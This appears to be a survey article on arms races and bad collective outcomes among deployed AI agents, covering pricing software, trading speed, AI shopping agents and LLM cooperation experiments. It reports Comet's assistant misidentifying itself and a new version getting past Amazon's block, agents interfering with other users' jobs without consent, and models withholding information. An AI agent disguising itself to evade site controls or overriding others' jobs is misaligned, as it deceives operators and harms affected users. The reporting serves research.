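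Competitors that buy their software from the same developer raise a different legal question, because they may have agreed through the developer. Lawyers call such an agreement a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the petrol study, describe the firms that adopt the software as the spokes.

Using the same software does not prove an agreement, since each firm may have bought it independently. Harrington (2024) proposes a test based on prices. The average price that adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if firms coordinated their decisions to adopt, but should not depend on that number if they decided independently. The test relies on a model of how the software sets prices. If the programs react to one another, prices might also rise with the number of adopters even though the firms never coordinated.

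Intent is harder to establish with language models. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion and got the answer that it would not. A merchant could accept that assurance in good faith and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He said a company cannot claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

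Lee's results make it harder to decide whom to hold responsible. An investigator may find that the firm that led prices up gained less than its rivals, and that the firm that gained most was a follower that never raised its price.

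## When do competing designs turn into an arms race?

An arms race is a sequence in which each party's investment prompts rivals to invest, largely to hold their relative position. The pricing example with one fast firm and one slow one does not fit this definition. Each firm's design changed what the other earned, but one firm's investment gave the other no reason to follow, since the slow firm would refuse faster software even if it were free.

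Interdependence leads to an arms race under three conditions. Rewards must depend on relative position, so that nobody gains if everyone improves equally. Rivals must be able to see an improvement and respond to it. And there must be no level of investment at which a party can stop without soon falling behind. The bicycle sale doesn't meet the last condition. Once both owners have tough agents, neither has anything further to invest in, so they reach their bad outcome in one step and stay there.

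### A contest for €100

Economists often model this kind of rivalry as a contest, following Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Suppose two firms' agents compete for a customer worth €100 to whichever firm wins, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of what the two spend on their agents. If firm 1 spends $x$ and firm 2 spends $y$, firm 1's expected payoff is

$$u_1 = 100\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x$$

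One more euro raises firm 1's expected winnings by about $100y/(x+y)^2$, so the firm keeps spending until that amount falls to €1. When both firms do this, they spend the same amount, so the condition becomes $100/(4x) = 1$ and each spends €25. Each wins half the time and keeps €25 on average. If neither spent anything and a coin toss decided the winner, each would keep €50 on average. But neither can count on the other to spend nothing, because a firm that spends €1 against a rival that spends nothing is certain to win.

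The firms can also arrive at €25 by reacting to each other. Firm 1's best reply to a rival that spends $y$ is to spend $10\sqrt{y} - y$. If firm 2 starts with €4, firm 1 answers with €16, firm 2 raises its spending to €24, and firm 1 goes to just under €25, where the escalation stops.

Each firm spends €25 on one contest and must spend again to win the next customer, so this stopping point is consistent with the condition that no level of investment is enough. Only the ratio of the firms' spending affects the odds. If cheaper computing lets the same money buy agents twice as good, the odds don't change and each firm still spends €25.

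With $n$ equal rivals, each spends $100(n-1)/n^2$ and the total is $100(n-1)/n$. The table gives the amounts in euros.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each keeps on average | Each would keep if nobody spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Firms also spend more when a small lead in spending has a larger effect on who wins. Suppose each firm's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its spending, so that a firm that outspends its rival two to one wins 80% of the time instead of 67%. Two rivals then spend €50 each and, on average, make no profit.

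In the model, this spending is a cost to the rivals, but part of it is income for the developers who sell them agents. The model also fixes the prize at €100, although better agents might enlarge it by finding customers neither firm would otherwise have served.

### Trading at high speed

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this rule rewards traders for being even slightly faster than their rivals. When the price of a share-index future moves in Chicago, the offers traders have posted in New York for a fund tracking the same index are briefly out of date. Those traders try to cancel their offers while others try to buy at the old price. All of them have seen the same news, so whoever's message arrives first wins, and the runner-up gets nothing.

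Budish and colleagues found that as traders became much faster, the median duration of these arbitrage opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit on each one hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

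In their model, spending on speed grows until it equals the whole prize. Ordinary investors pay for it, because traders who post offers must charge more to cover their losses to faster rivals.

Records of completed trades show only the winners of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

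A single race is worth only about half the smallest amount by which a price can move, but together the races cost investors roughly 50 pence for every £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without these races would reduce the cost of liquidity, meaning what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. Extrapolating to share trading worldwide puts the sums at stake at around $5 billion a year.

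That figure is an estimate of the prize, and firms may spend less than that on speed. In the simple contest model, six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion. The worldwide total also depends on how well nine weeks in London represent other markets and years.

Defenders of fast trading reply that it improves prices. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automated quotes in 2003 and found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large stocks. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that fast traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which makes prices more accurate.

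These findings are compatible with a wasteful race. Replacing people with software made trading cheaper, and investors benefit when prices reflect news within seconds. It is much harder to see how anyone but the fastest firm benefits when a price changes five millionths of a second earlier. The evidence for fast trading in general therefore does not justify the last increments of speed that decide the races.

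### Sellers that write for AI buyers

Online sellers may also enter an arms race, competing to have AI shopping agents pick their products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to measure what influences these agents' choices. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, with details from real Amazon listings, and an agent had to choose one for a typical person. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 models that their developers have since replaced.

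To see how a seller might adapt, the researchers ran 200 purchases, shuffling the products' positions each time, and randomly picked one of the products that had sold. They gave a second model the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 purchases with the same shuffles, so only the wording had changed.

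One rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was buying, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The result for Claude is only just statistically significant. The change was not significant in 75% of the combinations of product type and buying model, but some of the other changes were very large. A mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, and a phone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini.

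The agent always bought exactly one of the eight products, so every point of market share that one seller gained came from the other seven. Rivals can read a public listing and respond by rewriting their own, but it is less clear whether they would have to keep doing so. Allouah and colleagues changed one listing at a time, and they note that rewriting by several sellers at once could amplify or dampen the effect. A rewrite costs very little, so if a second one adds nothing, all eight sellers will rewrite once and stop, with shares perhaps close to where they began.

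Changes in the AI models that do the buying could keep sellers spending even if their competitors did nothing. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially although the products were the same. The preview had favoured products in the bottom row of the page, and the release favoured the top row. A seller who had adjusted a listing to suit the preview might have had to start again.

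Shoppers cannot easily correct these tendencies by instructing their agents. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore a product's position, it affected their choices almost as much as before. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it, but position still mattered.

Some of the ways sellers can appeal to an AI buyer are more useful to shoppers than others. An extra 0.1 stars in the average rating raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 15% and 20%, depending on the model. With that higher rating, a seller could have raised the price by about a quarter with Gemini, a third with Claude and two-thirds with GPT-4.1 without losing sales. A reward that large gives sellers a reason to make better products, but also to buy fake reviews.

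A "sponsored" label reduced the chance that an agent would choose a product from 10% to about 8% or 9%, which creates a different problem for shops that sell advertising. Advertisers could still profit, because an ad also buys a better position on the page, but an agent that discounts ads is worth less to these shops than a person who doesn't.

### Shops that block shopping agents

Some shops have responded by keeping agents out. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) expects a rough division between retailers that block agents and those that welcome them. Retailers like Amazon want to keep control of human shoppers because they can sell shoppers' attention to advertisers and pitch them extra purchases. Amazon has banned Muse, an agent from Meta, while Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has welcomed it. Amazon also has its own shopping tools, including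 an assistant called Rufus.

Doctorow (2026), in *Agents vs ecommerce*, takes the harsher view that online shops make money from hidden fees and prices that are hard to compare, so they were always going to block tools that compare prices automatically. But he also says shoppers can use agents to cheat, by endlessly renewing a temporary hold on a second-hand item so that nobody else can buy it. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, says that other sites block agents for security, or because they mistake them for programs that copy the site's contents.

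The best-documented dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Comet's string did not disclose that an AI agent was active. Disclosure would have let Amazon block the agent easily. Amazon (2025) alleged in a letter to Perplexity that Comet had misidentified itself as Google Chrome.

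Amazon added a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string after the block.

If the account is right, the episode follows the pattern of an arms race. The barrier worked only until Comet could pass it, and the new version of Comet will work only until Amazon can detect it. Blocking also penalises honest agents, since those that identify themselves are the easiest to turn away. Amazon and Comet's developer are making the investments, but the deployers are the shoppers, who can lose access without making any new choice.

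Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. Perplexity replied that "easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later.

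The Ninth Circuit then cancelled the order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the laws apply to whoever "accesses" a computer. On the evidence so far, that was the user, who used Comet's assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions, but in Smith's view they did not enter Amazon's computers by doing so. Smith limited the ruling to these facts and left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

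Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking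 Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

eBay has started to block some agents too, including Muse, as Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, reports. One person had used Muse for weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale before it lost access. In some later tests, Muse sent users to other websites that mirrored eBay's listings. Nothing indicates that Meta designed this as a way round the block, but it shows how an agent can make a barrier less effective without any new investment by its developer.

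There is little evidence about what these blocks cost. The district court found that Amazon had spent significantly more than $5,000 on responding to Comet, including employees' time on tools to detect and block it. But $5,000 is the legal minimum for such a claim, so the total is still largely unknown. The spending may not have to continue. If courts enforce Amazon's terms of service, or if shops and developers agree on how agents should identify themselves and what they may do, developers will gain less from disguising their agents and both sides can spend less.

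### Rivalry that makes agents better

Arms races can also produce useful skills. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that arms races give learning agents a steady supply of suitably difficult challenges. A beginner program that trains against a grandmaster loses every game, so its results don't show which of its moves were good. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half its games, and its opponent improves along with it. The researchers compare this to cheetahs and their prey, which each evolved to run faster in response to the other.

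The choice of opponents also matters. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against several pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies. It came to rival champion human players and could handle many styles of play.

Commercial rivalry could have similar benefits. If sellers exploit the weaknesses of AI buyers, developers have a reason to build agents that check descriptions against reviews and notice small price differences. Those skills would help a shopper even if every other shopper's agent had them too. By contrast, a trading firm's speed advantage of a few millionths of a second loses its value as soon as rivals match it.

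Useful by-products do not necessarily make the rivals better off. In the two-firm contest, suppose every euro spent on an agent also brings its owner 60 cents of benefits unrelated to the rival, such as fewer mistakes in routine orders. A euro of spending then has a net cost of only 40 cents, so each firm spends €62.50 instead of €25. Each firm's net cost is still €25, and it still keeps €25. Competition leads the firms to invest two and a half times as much in their agents, and the extra spending cancels out the by-product benefits. Customers may still benefit, and the effect on society depends on more than the rivals' payoffs.

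Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that arms races alone produce only limited innovation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, fewer strategies are worth playing as the players become more skilled. The few that remain beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so the players can keep switching among them without meeting anything new. Competition for scarce resources pushes agents to look for neglected opportunities, but it often leaves them unable to reach outcomes that require cooperation.

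Their evidence comes from games, simulations and biology, so it applies to commercial agents only by analogy. The closest parallel may be a shop that tries to block agents and a developer who disguises them. The two could go through many rounds of detection and evasion without making the agent any better at choosing products. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that innovation can keep building on itself only where the parties' interests are not completely opposed. A shop and a shopping agent could be in that position, since both can gain from a sale that would not otherwise have happened.

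## Under what conditions is the result bad for society?

A result can be bad in two senses. Another result might be better for everyone involved, or it might have a higher total payoff but leave some of them worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz invented a contract negotiation whose result is bad in one sense but not the other.

Player 1 picks either a strong model, which is costly, or a cheap one. Player 2 has the same two options and can also add a tool that supplies market prices. The contract creates a surplus $S$. Each player receives a share $\alpha_i$ of it and pays $c_i$ for the chosen design:

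$$u_i = \alpha_i S - c_i$$

Strong models increase the surplus. The tool increases it slightly and gives Player 2 a larger share. The table lists Player 1's payoff first, then Player 2's.

| | Player 1: strong | Player 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Player 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Player 2: strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Player 2: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

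Player 1 earns more with the cheap model whatever Player 2 chooses, for example 4.62 instead of 3.41 when Player 2 uses a cheap model without the tool. Player 2 earns most from the cheap model with the tool whichever model Player 1 uses, getting 5.04 if Player 1's model is strong and 3.90 if it is cheap. Both players therefore have a dominant choice, and in the only equilibrium each gets 3.90.

If both players used strong models and Player 2 left out the tool, Player 1 would get 3.91 and Player 2 would get 4.23. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-dominated, but Player 1 would gain only 0.01 from the change. If Player 1's strong model cost 1% more, Player 1 would get 3.87 instead of 3.91 and would prefer the equilibrium.

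Cheap models without the tool give the highest total, 8.47, compared with 7.80 in equilibrium. But Player 2 would be slightly worse off than in equilibrium, getting 3.85 instead of 3.90. Player 1 would gain 0.72 and could easily compensate Player 2 if the two could make a binding deal.

### Too much of one design, too little of another

The tool transfers more value from Player 1 to Player 2 than it creates. When both players have cheap models, adding the tool raises their total surplus by 0.24 before costs and shifts 0.72 from Player 1 to Player 2. Player 2 therefore gains 0.96, but the tool costs 0.91, which leaves a net gain of 0.05. Since Player 1 loses 0.72, the players are worse off by 0.67 in total.

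Interdependence can make people spend too little on their agents as well as too much. Suppose Player 2 has a strong model and no tool. If Player 1 upgrades from the cheap model to the strong one, Player 2's payoff rises from 2.24 to 4.23, while Player 1's falls from 4.84 to 3.91. The upgrade raises their combined payoff by about 1, but Player 1 loses because Player 1 pays its whole cost and gets less than half of the extra surplus.

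Whether the result is bad for society also depends on whose gains and losses we count. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the cost of a design as spending on computing and engineering, which uses up real resources. If the tool's price were instead pure profit for its seller, and we counted the seller, the equilibrium total would be 8.71, more than the 8.47 available without the tool. Similarly, the two firms with aggressive output agents lost less than their customers gained, so the result was good for society once the customers were counted.

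### Five conditions

A bad result is more likely when several of these conditions hold:

- A design moves more value than it creates.
- The design pays its owner whatever the others choose.
- The parties cannot enforce promises about their designs.
- The group is large and its members are anonymous.
- People outside the group bear the cost.

The contract negotiation has a bad result even though it involves only two players and harms no outsiders. This happens because the tool mostly shifts value between the players, Player 2 always benefits from including it, and no promise to leave it out would be binding.

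Society loses what the parties spend or destroy to get a larger share, as in the contest for a €100 customer and the bulk buying in the simulated supply chain. It does not lose when value only moves between parties. In Project Deal, better models shifted a few dollars per item from one colleague to another, with little visible effect on the number of deals.

The result can be bad even when neither side has a dominant choice. When two bicycle owners each chose between a flexible and a stubborn agent, each owner's best choice depended on the other's, yet a quarter of sales failed in the symmetric equilibrium. A dominant choice makes the problem harder to escape, because better information about the other side's design would not change anyone's decision.

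### What enforceable promises change

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which self-interest leads players away from a result they would all prefer. It instructed the models to maximise their own points.

When a game was played only once and the players had no way to make a deal, the newer models nearly always defected. The average payoff was only 7% of the way from the payoff when everyone defects to the payoff when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population of users who gradually switch to the models that earn more. The average fell to 2% as users abandoned more cooperative models such as GPT-4o, which had cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

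In another version, the agents could agree on contracts that made payments depend on each player's actions, and the software enforced them. The average payoff rose to 80% of the way to the payoff from universal cooperation, and to almost 100% after users had switched models. The pressure to copy successful designs therefore improved the result when contracts were enforced, although it had made the result worse without enforcement. Outside a simulation, someone would have to observe the agents' actions and collect the payments.

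Pairs that kept meeting also did well without contracts. When each round had an 80% chance of leading to another with the same partner, the average was 59%, and it again approached 100% after users switched. Agents that changed partners every round but could see records of past play reached only 23% to 32%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting a bias towards cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

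### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

Many agents will share resources with strangers they cannot recognise, reward or punish. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants that share an online service. Each assistant can send as many requests as its user might want, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone.

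Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a total of 9,216 strategies for three games. Some prompts called for a selfish strategy and others for a collective one, using several synonyms for each. Each model first described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program, so running games with many players took little compute.

All three games last 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round:

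- **Public goods:** each player keeps a point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives two points if at least half the group gives up one point each.
- **Common resource:** players harvest something like a forest, either gently or intensively. If everyone harvests a full forest intensively in the same round, nothing grows back.

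Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, either selfish or collective. After each series of games, each user compared earnings with one other user picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The table shows the population after about 2,000 repetitions. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

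| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Selfish designs took over in groups of 64 in all three games. In groups of four, most users were selfish in two of the games, but welfare was much higher in all three.

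Chance helps explain why cooperation survives in small groups. If half the users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective users. These groups earn a lot, so other users copy their members. A random group of 64 is almost never all collective, so collective users there nearly always share their gains with selfish ones.

A group can also fail when selfishness is not a dominant choice, as in the collective risk game. A player gains by contributing if the contribution brings the group up to the threshold. If each of the others contributes half the time, this happens in 38% of rounds in a group of four but only about 10% in a group of 64.

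Welfare fell even though one of the models behaved well. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies kept welfare fairly high even in groups where all of them came from selfish prompts. But when users could copy each other in groups of 64, selfish GPT users grew to 65% of the population, selfish Gemini users made up only 16%, and welfare fell to 4%. If users pay for each use of a model, GPT's developer would gain sales despite this fall in welfare.

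Good instructions did not always prevent a bad result either. In the common resource game, groups of 64 all using Gemini's collective strategies reached only about 50% welfare.

Differences in earnings only weakly affect whom users copy in this simulation. A user copies an equally successful user half the time, and the largest possible difference in earnings raises this to only 73%. Willis and colleagues found that changing the strength of this effect changed the results, but larger groups remained more likely to end badly.

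### Do people give their agents selfish instructions?

The simulation assumes that people choose what earns them more money. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports what 460 participants actually did in an experiment. Groups of four had ten rounds to put 80 tokens into a shared account. If they fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some participants decided on each contribution themselves, while others programmed an agent in advance and could not change it during the game.

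The people who programmed agents contributed in more rounds, but their groups were not more successful. When participants could choose among five amounts in each round, 91% of the groups without agents reached the target, significantly more than the groups with agents. With three amounts, success rates were similar. Results were also more unequal in the groups with agents. The agents' main weakness seems to have been imprecision, because a fixed program often cannot adjust near the end as a person can.

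Later results are less encouraging. RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes a study by Terrucha and Nils Köbis of four games in which people could set an agent's rules, goals, training data or prompt. Delegation reduced cooperation in three of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a version of Chicken. It made people more generous in the fourth, where they divided money with someone else. People were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more. This supports the assumption that users respond to earnings, though these people were learning from their own results and not copying strangers.

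### When better agents crowd a scarce resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) asks whether more sophisticated agents share a resource better. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that can serve between one and six of them. An agent scores a point if it requests the resource and there is enough for every agent that requested it, or if it holds back and there is too little. Otherwise it loses a point.

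The agents ran on tiny models such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose them to represent cars or medical devices that run a small model without a reliable internet connection. The models predicted demand from recent figures. Johnson then made the population more sophisticated in steps by mixing different models, letting agents learn from their results, and letting them form groups with similar agents.

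When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. When it could serve more than about half, the populations with mixed models and learning almost never overloaded it. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents, and concluded that designers can divide capacity by the number of agents to tell in advance whether sophistication will help.

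The comparison is less straightforward than this rule suggests. Johnson set the simplest agents to request the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, so their average demand matched capacity from the start. The other agents had neither number. In the population with groups, only three or four of the seven agents requested the resource on average, even when it could serve more, so they avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused.

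Johnson also reports that some agents score well while the system fails. With capacity for only one agent, the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet one type of agent in the population with groups won 84% of the time. Agents could have won by using the resource in at most 8.5% of rounds, so this type scored mostly by correctly staying away. A medical monitor that never got to send its data would also score well by this measure.

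*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes a similar game played by commercial models, in which four agents shared a resource that could serve two. Larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that flipped coins would have overloaded it in 31%. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs with large and small models also differed in other ways, including the personalities in the agents' prompts.

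A cleaner experiment uses newer models. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents submit jobs to two simulated servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. Nine jobs remained before the last round. The recovered server could complete six and the other server two, so the group could finish eight.

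Ezaki and colleagues told the agents how a server might recover and showed them a record of a successful request. In each of 24 runs, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents then chose the recovered server. That server finished six jobs while the other sat idle. Any one agent would have raised its chance of success from two-thirds to 100% by switching, so the outcome was not an equilibrium. The agents had the same model and the same information, and they reached the same conclusion. They had no conflict of interest that would explain the outcome.

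All five models in the study left capacity unused after agents shared such a record. Giving each agent a different number helped with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, even without an explanation of what the number was for. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also found that copies of one model coordinate best when they need to match choices. In larger team games with three possible actions, most models did worse than the Nash equilibrium.

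### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

People who share a resource could also share an agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator for all users with teams in which each user has their own agent. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers who share a budget for AI jobs, programmers who share a queue for merging code before a release, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups that order food or book a trip together.

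Separate agents produced worse group results than a coordinator in all four settings, even when they could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing the research budget achieved 30% of the best possible value with messages and 7% without, compared with 64% for the coordinator. The gap was smaller in the merge queue, where teams achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams.

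Selfishness explains only part of this gap. In the research setting, many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the group orders and bookings, users' special requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but that agent often paid before reading the message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without this block.

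GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total value than other runs of the same scenario, but some people ended up worse off, as in the contract negotiation.

Better instructions can also remove the gap. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the teams' agents not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded in 95% of cases, up from 71% and above the coordinator's 84%.

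Paliskara and colleagues assigned users to one set-up or the other, so their results do not show which one users would choose. A researcher with a low-priority job might prefer a private agent to a coordinator that puts more valuable jobs first. If enough researchers chose private agents, the group could end up with separate agents even though it would produce more with a coordinator.

Upgrading the models may not solve such problems. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied agents that were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

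### When outsiders pay

The people who choose the designs can also benefit while others are harmed. Petrol stations in small German markets earned higher margins once all of them had pricing software, and drivers paid more as a result. Willis and colleagues mention a case in which AI crawlers, competing to download training data, sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went offline. This harmed the sites' owners and visitors, who had not deployed any of the crawlers.

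Competition for profit can also lower quality without anyone intending it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 agents sell answers to arithmetic problems. The simulation replaces bankrupt agents with altered copies of profitable ones. In one version of the market, accuracy collapsed, although the market did not reward inaccuracy. Customers of a real service like this would get more wrong answers.

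A result that seems cooperative to the group can also be worse for the public, such as when competing sellers all choose agents that are reluctant to cut prices.

### What simple games can show about real deployments

A simple game can show that ordinary incentives are enough to produce a bad result without malice or malfunction, but it is harder to tell which feature of the game is responsible. When Willis and colleagues increased the group size in the public goods game from 4 to 64, they also cut a contributor's return on each point contributed from 0.5 points to about 0.03. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a larger group from that of a weaker incentive to contribute.

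The percentages also depend on how the prompt is worded. Mori and Johnson had three agents compete for a resource that could serve one. Agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, and agents told to be optimistic did so in 89%. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also warns that its results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. Most models can follow an explicit instruction to play the best response, but then the person who wrote the prompt has done much of the strategic thinking.

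Simulations leave out things that could make the real result better or worse. Willis and colleagues' agents cannot talk, build a reputation or change their strategy during a game, and their users have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. Communication might help agents share a server fairly, but it might also help sellers keep prices high. Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk, not forecasts.

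The games are most informative about deployments that resemble them. A busy online service with thousands of anonymous agents, each deciding too quickly for a person to approve, is fairly close to the 64-player games. A marketplace that verifies its traders and enforces their contracts is closer to the versions of *CoopEval* in which cooperation survived. A service's operator could check its records to see whether heavy users get more done at others' expense, and whether other users then start to copy them.

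## How can a model that nobody uses change the outcome?

A regulator or marketplace can respond to bad results by changing the rules, for example by letting agents exchange messages. If it chooses the rules based on which models it expects people to deploy, the outcome can depend on models that people could deploy but don't. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart call this the Poisoned Apple effect in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*. The paper takes its payoffs from the GLEE games.

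In this analysis, the regulator considers several sets of rules. For each set, it works out the Nash equilibrium between two deployers, Alice and Bob, who each pick one of the available models. It then adopts the set whose equilibrium is fairest or most efficient, depending on its goal.

### Alice gains from a model she does not use

In one example, Alice's and Bob's agents bargain over a sum of money, and the regulator wants a fair division. If one side gets a share $p$, the score is

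$$\text{fairness} = 1 - 4(p - 0.5)^2$$

An even split scores 1, a 55–45 split 0.99 and a 60–40 split 0.96. The regulator can decide whether each agent knows the other side's preferences, whether the agents can exchange messages, and how many rounds they have.

At first there are four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B. The fairest rules allow messages, keep preferences private and give the agents 12 rounds. Then a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, becomes available. Under the old rules Alice would switch to it, and fairness would fall from 1.000 to 0.976. The regulator therefore lets each agent know the other side's preferences. Under the new rules, neither Alice nor Bob wants Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fairness is 0.990.

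| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Fairness | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, old rules | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Five models, old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Five models, new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The release leaves Alice 0.03 better off and Bob 0.04 worse off, so it mostly moves value from Bob to Alice. The fairness score does not depend on which side gets more, so the regulator has no reason to prefer an outcome that favours Bob.

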